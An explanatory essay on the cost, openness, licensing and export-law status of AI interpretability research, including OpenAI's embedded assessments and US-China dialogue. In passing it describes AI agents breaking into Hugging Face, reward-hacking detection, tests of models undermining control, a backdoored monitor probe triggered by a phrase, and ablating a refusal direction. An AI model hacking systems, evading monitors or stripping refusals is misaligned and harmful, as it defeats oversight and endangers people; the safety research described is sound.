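A laboratory that wants to repeat another's interpretability work needs the method, the software, the trained dictionary or probe, and usually the model. Most companies in the field publish their methods and many of their findings. They are much less likely to share the software needed to apply those methods to the largest models, or dictionaries for closed-weight models.

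### What a dictionary costs at frontier scale

To train a dictionary, researchers first have to collect activations, which take up far more space than the text they come from. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, represents every token at every layer as 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, the storage for one layer is:

7,168 × 2 bytes = 14,336 bytes per token

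14,336 bytes × 1 billion tokens ≈ 14 terabytes

The text itself takes about four bytes per token, so one layer's activations need more than 3,000 times as much space.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post from February 2026, explains how the company collected activations from one layer of this model for 3 billion tokens. By the calculation above, those activations take up 43 terabytes, which Goodfire compressed to about 33. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but a model of this size needs billions.

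Speed was the harder problem. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken 347 days. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and ten such machines could finish in six hours. It did this by modifying SGLang, a free program for running models quickly. SGLang merges text from unrelated requests, cuts long documents into chunks and divides the work of each layer among the eight chips. Software that simply saved whatever passed through would end up with fragments of many documents in no useful order. Goodfire's version works like this:

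1. It reads the activations at a point where the chips have already combined their partial results, so it doesn't have to assemble them.
2. It copies them to a reserved part of the chip's own memory, which lets the model continue without waiting.
3. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory, using a small record of which text each token came from.
4. Another process sorts the tokens back into their original documents, compresses them and writes them to disk.

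The run used 80 chips for six hours, which would cost $1,440 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Goodfire says a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which would have cost about $40,000. The saving may not have covered the engineers' pay, but Goodfire can reuse the software for other layers and models.

Larger dictionaries cost much more to train. OpenAI's researchers trained one for GPT-4 with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. The table gives a rough estimate of what similar work would cost on a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 61 layers. The estimate assumes six arithmetic operations per dictionary parameter per token, 400 trillion useful operations per second on each chip, and software that can save every layer in one run without slowing down.

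| | Modest dictionary, one layer | Large dictionary, one layer | Large dictionaries, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 131,072 | 16 million | 16 million |
| Tokens | 3 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Activations before compression | 43 terabytes | 570 terabytes | 35,000 terabytes |
| Chip-hours to collect activations | 480 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Chip-hours to train | 23 | 38,000 | 2.3 million |
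| Computing cost | $1,500 | $130,000 | $7 million |

More efficient training software could lower these figures, while failed attempts, storage and salaries would raise them. Seven million dollars is too much for most university groups, but Anthropic took in that much about every two hours in the first half of 2026. Cost is therefore a far greater barrier to this work for academics than for rival developers.

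Google DeepMind has spent on this scale and given away the results. For Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of more than 400 dictionaries, it stored about 22,500 terabytes of activations and used more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, it stored about 110,000 terabytes and trained more than a trillion dictionary parameters. People who download these dictionaries don't need the stored activations and only have to run the model on the texts that interest them, so they avoid nearly all of the expense.

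### Who releases what

In 2024 Anthropic described dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and let readers browse many of the features along with texts that activate them. It kept the dictionaries private, though outsiders couldn't have used them without Claude's weights.

Anthropic has been more open with its later work on circuit tracing, which follows how features in one layer influence features in later layers as a model produces an answer. It published the method in March 2025, along with findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later it released a code library, built by participants in its fellowship programme, that applies the method to open-weight models. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, lists a replication of the method on a simple, already understood mechanism among its research for June 2025, three months after Anthropic published it.

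In 2024, OpenAI similarly released its training code and dictionaries for GPT-2, which was then five years old. It kept the GPT-4 dictionary private but let people view some of its features.

The Llama Scope team, led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, kept back much less. It trained 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and released them with the code. The team had no closed model to protect. It built on an American company's weights, and American researchers can now use the result for free.

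| Developer | Method | Code | Trained dictionaries | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Released | Released for open-weight models; withheld for Claude | Withheld for Claude | Released selectively |
| OpenAI | Released | Released for GPT-2 | Released for GPT-2; withheld for GPT-4 | Released selectively |
| Google DeepMind | Released | Partly released | Released for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3; withheld for Gemini, if they exist | Released selectively |
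| Goodfire | Mostly released | Platform withheld | Released for two Llama models, DeepSeek R1 and an image model | Released for much of its own research |
| Llama Scope team | Released | Released | Released | Released |

In the table, "released selectively" can mean very different amounts of publishing, because outsiders don't know what a company has found and decided not to publish. Anthropic, for example, may publish most of what it learns about Claude or only a small part.

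Goodfire released the Llama dictionaries in January 2025. That April, according to its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, it released two dictionaries for R1, DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters, and one of the datasets used to train them. It had trained them with custom software for running large models. In May it released the dictionary behind an image editor, according to its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*. Goodfire mentioned another new dictionary in the February 2026 post about Kimi K2 Thinking, but did not announce there that it was releasing the dictionary or the modified version of SGLang.

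Goodfire may have become more protective as investors put in more money. But the company called the Kimi work an initial pass, so the dictionary may not have been good enough to share. Goodfire also explained its engineering in enough detail to save another skilled team some time.

Goodfire still publishes its findings. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which has 18 authors and came with a full paper, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and describes probes that detect it. Goodfire published it on the same website that invites visitors to see prices for Silico and request a demonstration. A company that sells monitoring has good reason to publish evidence that monitoring works, provided customers still need help setting it up.

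The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, is the best-known measure of openness in AI. It rates how much developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users, but it doesn't measure interpretability specifically. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and covered a different set of companies, which may explain part of the fall. A developer could also disclose less about its training data while still publishing interpretability research. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools, in the same month that the lower scores were published.

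### Licences, patents and secrecy

People who download a free dictionary also have to follow the licence of the model it was made for. Google lets anyone use the Gemma Scope dictionaries commercially if they give credit, but it prohibits certain uses of the Gemma 2 models. Meta's licence for the Llama 3 models requires a company to ask for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out, which mainly affects a handful of Meta's largest competitors. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

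SGLang's open licence, Apache 2.0, lets a company change the program, use its version commercially and keep the changes secret. Goodfire could therefore make SGLang much more useful for interpretability and keep the improvement proprietary.

Patents would be a different way to keep an advantage, because an inventor has to publish a method in order to patent it. Rivals could then read how it works but couldn't use it commercially without permission. For interpretability, this protection has several weaknesses:

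- A mathematical formula can't be patented by itself, so an applicant has to claim a particular technical use of it.
- Nobody can patent a method that is already public. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply, but most other countries give them little or no such time. It is therefore too late to patent the basic sparse autoencoder described in 2023.
- A patent applies only in the country that grants it. An American patent would not stop a laboratory in Shanghai from using the method there.
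- A company that trains a dictionary on its own computers leaves little for a patent owner to see, so infringement would be hard to prove.

Patent offices also usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so in November 2026 applications filed since May 2025 could still be secret. Even a granted patent might not stop others from using a technique. In 2016 Google obtained an American patent on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, and researchers have continued to use it. Large companies often hold patents mainly to defend themselves if someone else sues.

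Secrecy protects software and trained artefacts better than patents do, but it protects ideas less well. A company loses trade secret protection once it publishes the secret. Ideas also leave with employees, who aren't allowed to take the code or the dictionary but will remember which approaches failed. Tom McGrath came to Goodfire from DeepMind and Nick Cammarata from OpenAI, and California, where much of the industry is based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

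### What Goodfire can publish about OpenAI

Outsiders can also learn about closed models if a developer gives them access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In November OpenAI announced embedded assessments, in which researchers from Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR work inside the company. Apollo Research and METR test AI models for dangerous behaviour.

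ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the researchers can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). This access removes the main obstacle to interpretability research on closed models, at least for the people OpenAI admits.

Goodfire will use its platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. According to IT之家, Goodfire calls the work "model forensics" and will have access to internal signals from training, which could reveal problems that ordinary monitoring misses. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

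That promise leaves Goodfire and OpenAI considerable discretion over what to publish. Goodfire could publish a general lesson that every developer could use, such as that a certain kind of reward teaches models to hide mistakes, or it could publish only a description of how well its platform worked. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. The arrangement looks to thezvi a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It is probably closer to consulting than to an audit, since its purpose is to help OpenAI fix its models, but if Goodfire publishes anything, it will be more open than most consultants.

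Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

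Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitoring missed 30 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, and OpenAI asks it to remove the explanation of how those 30 succeeded. Readers would still learn that the monitoring has a serious weakness and that some evidence is missing, which is most of what the public needs to judge OpenAI. But other developers couldn't check their own monitoring for the same weakness, so the report would be much less use to them in improving their own systems.

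OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees. The company may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. Some of this is reasonable, because a full description of a monitoring system could help people evade it. But a company can also cite security when it is protecting a competitive advantage, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the real reason.

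The terms of the other agreements vary considerably. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. thezvi reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there, though the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

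Apollo's terms are still better than some earlier ones because they give OpenAI less control over what Apollo publishes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request specific removals, which Apollo can then disclose, rather than approve the whole text.

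Critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise instead. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months earlier, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which is far more than a six-week or four-month pilot provides.

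Employees may also be careful about what they tell the assessors. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. All three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

Goodfire has another reason to be careful, because it also wants to sell to OpenAI's competitors. Its researchers may learn things at OpenAI that would help them at Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols, presumably to limit such transfers. If these rules work, they protect OpenAI's secrets but also slow the spread of knowledge that Goodfire could otherwise pass on to other companies.

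### Cammarata's case for reading the neurons directly

A month before these agreements, Goodfire published a result that could make private dictionaries less valuable. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay dated 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can understand most neurons without a dictionary. He had helped popularise the opposite view, that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

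His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1, which he now thinks detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

He explains many other mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think they were unrelated, as they would be under superposition.

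Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit treats each side, or "pole", separately. thezvi quotes these estimates:

| Result | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
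| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and leaves the details of the larger models to a planned technical companion paper.

The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI explained in GPT-2 XL in 2023, though some enthusiasts compared the two figures. The earlier team required a short explanation to capture most of a neuron's variation. The new audit tests only whether a pole has one main job, and it uses a much newer model. Counting poles can also raise the score, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

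His newer figure of 70% is at least for the same model, GPT-2 XL. It comes from a sample of 500 neurons, so the random error is only about four percentage points either way. It is still unclear how strictly he judged whether a neuron had one main meaning.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. The dispute is partly about words, because "V shapes" is one concept to Cammarata and could be several to someone else. To help settle it, researchers could test whether people who know only a neuron's label can predict when it fires on new inputs.

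Even if the estimates are right, many neurons remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles. That matters a great deal for ruling out hidden deception, though it may not matter for learning what the model generally does.

According to a post that thezvi quotes, much of the excitement came from OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability, while specialists were calmer. The specialists it names include Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper on the GPT-4 dictionary. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, was among the enthusiasts, but he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right", or could be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them.

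The essay is good evidence that venture funding hasn't stopped companies from publishing important ideas. Goodfire let competitors read the argument and test it on models that anyone can download, when it could have kept the essay for its customers. It also had commercial reasons to publish, since it sells tools and expertise that more companies will want if they believe their models can be understood. But in October it had published mainly the idea and the headline numbers, and other researchers would need the companion paper to check the audit properly.

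If Cammarata is right, a private dictionary loses much of its value, because anyone with a model's weights already has its neurons. Nobody would need to spend the $7 million estimated above on training dictionaries, though somebody would still have to work out what the neurons mean. If an AI system could label a pole for 10 cents, labelling all of Qwen3-32B would cost about $330,000, which several universities could share. A company could keep its labels private, but others could reproduce them for any open-weight model. They couldn't do this for closed models, because they have no access to the neurons or the dictionaries.

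Dictionaries might remain useful even then. The neurons in Cammarata's audit sit inside each layer, but many dictionaries decompose the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thinks the parts of the network containing these neurons are already fairly easy to work with. He thinks the residual stream will need a method that finds groups of related directions, and that attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, will need another method.

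Cheaper interpretability could also give companies more to protect. Ball imagines developers reducing a model's tendency to cheat or deceive, and monitoring the model in use with something close to a perfect brain scan. A developer that could do this for its own closed model would have a better product and good reason to keep secret its map of what each neuron does.

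## How does commercial value change cooperation between rival states?

A developer that hides its map of a model's neurons from competitors also hides it from scientists in rival states, even if no government would object to them seeing it. Commercial value can therefore end cooperation between countries without anyone deciding to end it. But governments also have their own reasons to share or withhold research, which often have little to do with its commercial value.

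### What a government risks

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state takes when its scientists work on AI safety with a rival's:

1. The work makes AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways.
2. It helps the rival's AI more than the state's own.
3. It reveals something about other strategic technology. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure.
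4. It gives the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Losing a trade secret isn't on the list. Bucknall and colleagues mention sensitive commercial information separately, as something a state wouldn't want to reveal when it shares a safety technique. In their framework, commercial value matters when it comes with a change in one of the four risks. They don't rate interpretability, but applying their risks to it gives roughly this picture:

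| Risk | Research on small open models in 2023 | Tools that companies now use or sell |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI in general | Low, because explaining small models gave developers little they could apply | Higher, because developers can use probes to train better models |
| A rival that catches up | Low, because nobody had much of a lead | Higher for software that handles the largest models, which few organisations have |
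| Exposure of other strategic technology | Very low | Higher for probes that detect cyberattacks or weapons work, because their training examples show what experts consider dangerous |
| Chances to do harm | Low, because hardly anyone relied on the tools | Higher, because a flaw hidden in a shared monitor could let misuse through |

Most of these changes happened because the tools became useful, whether or not anyone sold them. If a charity had built the same probes and given them away, a government would have just as much reason to worry about how its rival could use them.

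Selling a monitor does add to the risk of harm when customers aren't allowed to read its code, because the supplier could hide a backdoor in it. For example, the supplier could train a probe to ignore any conversation that contains a certain phrase, and the customer's tests would probably never include that phrase. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, so that people are more likely to find a hidden backdoor, but customers can't check a proprietary monitor this way.

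### Where interpretability fits

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research. They judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against any of them. Interpretability isn't one of the four, but parts of it resemble each:

| Area | How challenging | Similar work in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
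| Verification: ways to check a claim about an AI system | Less | Testing whether a model has really lost an ability that its developer says it removed |
| Protocols: shared rules and best practices | Less | A standard way to report how much misuse a probe misses |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | More | Software that collects activations and trains dictionaries |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | More | Searching a model's features for dangerous knowledge |

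Bucknall and colleagues cite NNsight and NDIF, which give researchers access to the internals of open-weight models, as an example of software infrastructure for safety research. They worry that general-purpose tools can also help people build more capable models, although they think one more tool may make little difference when so many already exist. Companies are most likely to keep this kind of general-purpose software private, so there are both commercial and strategic objections to sharing it.

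Commercial value affects cooperation least when states are working on protocols, because a reporting standard is useless to a company unless others adopt it. A government also reveals nothing by agreeing to one.

The favourable verdict on verification is harder to apply to interpretability. Verification mostly checks existing claims, so the parties can limit in advance what it reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors with a set resolution. Interpretability researchers usually look for properties that nobody has claimed, and may find some the model's developer didn't know about. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same concern about formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to check a system and can also uncover unknown properties.

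### A simple model of sharing

A small model with invented numbers shows how commercial value can undermine sharing. Two sides each have a result the other lacks. Each gains s = 3 if the other discloses its result and loses c if it discloses its own, perhaps because it gives up sales or a technical lead. If both share, each ends up with s − c, or 3 − c.

| Loss from disclosing (c) | Both share | Only one shares | Neither shares |
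|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 each | 0 for the side that shares, 3 for the other | 0 each |
| 2 | 1 each | −2 for the side that shares, 3 for the other | 0 each |
| 4 | −1 each | −4 for the side that shares, 3 for the other | 0 each |

When c is 0, neither side loses anything by sharing. Neither gains directly from its own disclosure either, but scientists like to publish, which is enough reason to share. Interpretability in 2023 was close to this case.

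When c is 2, both sides are better off if both share than if neither does. But each side gains 2 by withholding its own result rather than sharing it, whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 4, both sides would be worse off with an agreement to share than without one, even if both kept it.

Sides that expect to deal with each other again can sometimes escape the dilemma. Suppose that they exchange results once a year, that each stops for good if the other withholds, and that p is the chance each year that relations remain good enough for another exchange. Continued sharing is then worth (s − c)/(1 − p) on average, while a side that withholds now gets s once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as withholding when:

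p ≥ c/s

When c is 2, cooperation holds only if the chance of another exchange is at least two in three. At that minimum, each side can expect three exchanges on average, worth 1 each, which equals the 3 it could get by withholding once. If c rises to 2.7, the chance has to be at least 90%. Commercial value can therefore make cooperation fragile even when both sides would still gain from every exchange, especially between governments whose relations can change within months.

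The model treats s as fixed, but a result worth selling is usually also valuable to the side that receives it. If s rose to 6 while c rose from 0 to 2, each side would gain 4 from an exchange instead of 3, and a one-in-three chance of another exchange would be enough to sustain cooperation. So commercial value doesn't always make cooperation less attractive, but it does when disclosure becomes more costly without the other side's results becoming correspondingly more useful.

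The two sides may also have different amounts to lose. Suppose that the American side would lose 4 by disclosing and the Chinese side would lose 1, and that s is 3 for both. If both shared, the American side would be worse off by 1 and the Chinese side better off by 2. The total gain would still be 1, but the Americans would have no reason to agree unless China offered something else.

In some cases the leader gains from its own disclosure, so c is negative. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons. A published probe design can likewise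 be explained in a few pages, but explaining a company's whole monitoring platform would also reveal a lot about how the company runs its models.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

A company and its government also lose different things when a result becomes public. Publishing a result that is worth a lot to a company can be harmless to its country, and a result that is free to download can still worry a defence ministry.

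| | Little strategic sensitivity | High strategic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Freely available | A dictionary for GPT-2 | A way to stop an open-weight model from refusing dangerous requests |
| Kept private | Probes that find names and addresses in an online shop's conversations | A detector of cyberattack requests, along with its training examples |

In 2024 researchers showed that removing a single direction from the activations of open-weight chat models largely stops them from refusing harmful requests. No company lost a sale when the researchers published this method, but a government worried about terrorism might have preferred them not to. By contrast, Rakuten and Goodfire may not want a competitor to have their probes for personal information, but Japan and the United States would lose nothing if a Chinese retailer protected its customers' addresses equally well.

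States also disagree about what is sensitive. CTGT removed political censorship from DeepSeek's R1 as a product demonstration for an American audience. China requires public chatbots to follow political rules, so its government might regard the same technique as a security problem.

Governments could cooperate on some work that companies treat as secret, if they were willing to pay for it. When sharing a tool would cause a commercial loss but no strategic one, a government can fund a university to produce an open version. Funding an open version doesn't solve the problem when the research itself is dangerous to share.

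### How companies spread methods across borders

Commerce can also encourage sharing between countries. Goodfire has tested its tools on several Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3-32B, and has released dictionaries for R1. Like CTGT, it didn't need an agreement with the Chinese developers to do this. Some of what it learned about their models is now public, so the developers can use it too.

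Goodfire's published findings advertise its tools, so c can be negative for the findings even when it is high for the software. A supplier with many customers also spreads methods among them, which a developer working only on its own model does not do.

Companies carried AI research between the United States and China long before interpretability was for sale. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, in which each layer adds to what it receives from earlier layers instead of replacing it. The residual stream, which many interpretability researchers study, is named after this idea. Microsoft surely hoped to profit from the laboratory, but it let the team publish, and developers around the world used the result.

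This kind of exchange has limits. Goodfire's platform is still private, and even if the company would sell it to any American developer, it may be unable or unwilling to sell it to a Chinese one. Export rules might prevent the sale, or American customers might object. Goodfire's work on Chinese models also involves no joint research. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which parties work together, from coordination, in which they agree on goals and pursue them separately. Researchers who only build on one another's publications do neither, and commercial interests can't easily stop them as long as someone keeps publishing, whereas either partner in a collaboration can stop it by refusing to take part.

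Universities still collaborate a good deal. Researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than those in any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American work has no foreign co-authors. University researchers usually have no product to protect. But as tools for studying the largest models move into companies, academics may have less to contribute to the most advanced work.

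### Why publication matters in export law

American export controls largely exempt research intended for publication, but not proprietary research. A company that keeps a result private therefore also gives up this exemption.

The distinction goes back to the Cold War. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), scientists worried that efforts to keep technology from potential adversaries could restrain the open exchange of basic science. President Reagan responded with directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and distinguished it from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent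 possible". According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189*, the government would have to classify the research if national security required control.

The directive covered only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology that may also have military uses, apply the same idea more widely. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that under the EAR, unlike the separate rules for arms exports, fundamental research can take place outside universities, so a company such as Goodfire can do it too.

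The exemption is in section 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. In the version of January 2025, it applies if the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that the intention counts even if no journal accepts the paper. Some common contract terms are compatible with the exemption and others aren't:

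| Term of the project | Does the exemption still apply? |
|---|---|
| A company may briefly delay publication to protect patent rights | Yes |
| A sponsor may check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal secrets it supplied | Yes |
| A sponsor must approve publication of the results | No |
| Only people of certain nationalities may take part | No |
| A company decides to keep the code proprietary | Not for the code |

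The rows on approval and nationality follow *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Because the exemption bars nationality limits, a project that excluded Chinese citizens as a precaution could lose the exemption that made its work easy to share with everyone else.

Suppose an American company and a university in Shanghai want to build a probe that detects when an AI agent is about to break into another computer system. They use Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public, and agree to publish the method, the code and the probe. The project should count as fundamental research, so they can exchange unfinished code and drafts without an American export licence. For the same reason, Chinese citizens can work on the project in the company's California office. The rules can otherwise treat giving controlled technology to a foreign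 citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

After nine months the probe works well, and the company decides to sell it. From then on the EAR apply to the unpublished code and probe. The method remains exempt if the partners are still free to publish it, and everything they have already published remains public. The company must now check whether it may send the next version to Shanghai, although the probe is no more dangerous than before. If the company later lifts the restrictions on publication, the exemption can apply again.

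Even when the EAR apply, whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology, its destination, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Much ordinary commercial technology can go to China without one. But sending anything covered by the EAR to an organisation on the department's Entity List generally requires a licence. The department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, to that list in January 2025. An American company would therefore probably need a licence to send Zhipu's researchers an unpublished probe, though they could download a published one like anyone else.

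Export controls favour patents over secrecy, because a company can patent a method and still publish it. But patents protect interpretability methods poorly, so companies tend to keep them secret, and export controls can then apply.

Access to closed models creates a further problem, because the exemption covers research results but not controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work. The University of California warns that even fundamental research may require a licence if it involves access to controlled technology or a non-disclosure agreement covering controlled information. The controls can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of the most capable closed models, then announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. A joint project on an open-weight model avoids this uncertainty.

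The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments show how much a contract's wording could matter if foreign scientists took part. OpenAI's right to ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information resembles the check the exemption allows, at least for information OpenAI supplied. METR's earlier terms required OpenAI's staff to approve its post, which looks more like a restriction on publication.

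A project that is exempt in the United States may still need permission in China, which has its own controls. Since August 2020, China has required a licence to export some AI technology, such as systems that recommend content based on user data. Chinese rules can contain similar exemptions for science. The controls on rare-earth technology that China announced in October 2025, and suspended the following month, excluded technology that was already public or belonged to basic scientific research. That exclusion wouldn't cover an interpretability project, so the Shanghai university would have to check which rules apply to its code. If the partners wanted to train the probe on real conversations with Chinese users, they would also have to consider China's data laws.

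### What the United States and China have discussed

Official talks have so far focused on incidents, testing and human control. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe government cooperation on AI as much more limited than cooperation between academics or companies.

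The talks became more regular in 2026. In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, after a summit in Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and China calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

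On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

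Interpretability doesn't appear in these public descriptions of the official talks, though the delegations may have discussed it in private. Scientists from both countries did address it in unofficial exchanges, such as the two editions of the Singapore Consensus.

The governments' choice of subjects only partly matches the advice of Bucknall and colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues count standards for reporting AI incidents among protocols, one of the less challenging areas for cooperation. They consider evaluations more challenging, partly because testers often need techniques that bring out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models. The governments seem willing to discuss evaluations despite these risks. They may have left interpretability out because officials can act on a safety test result more easily than on a disputed account of what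 a model's neurons do.

Interpretability could still become relevant through the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. The other government would want to know whether the agent had made a mistake, followed someone's orders or pursued a goal of its own, and a developer that had examined the model's activations might have the best answer.

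It could pass on that answer without revealing its tools, but the other government would have to take the company's word for it. To check the answer, foreign experts would need the probe and access to the model. The company has commercial reasons to refuse this, and its government has strategic reasons to protect both. The two sides could prepare by agreeing on a published method and testing it on open-weight models. After an incident, each government could then ask its own developers to apply that method, though it would still have to trust the other's developers to report their results honestly.

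Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Other experts who spoke to VOA expect incident notification at most, and no technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results in September might be close to the most the current relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

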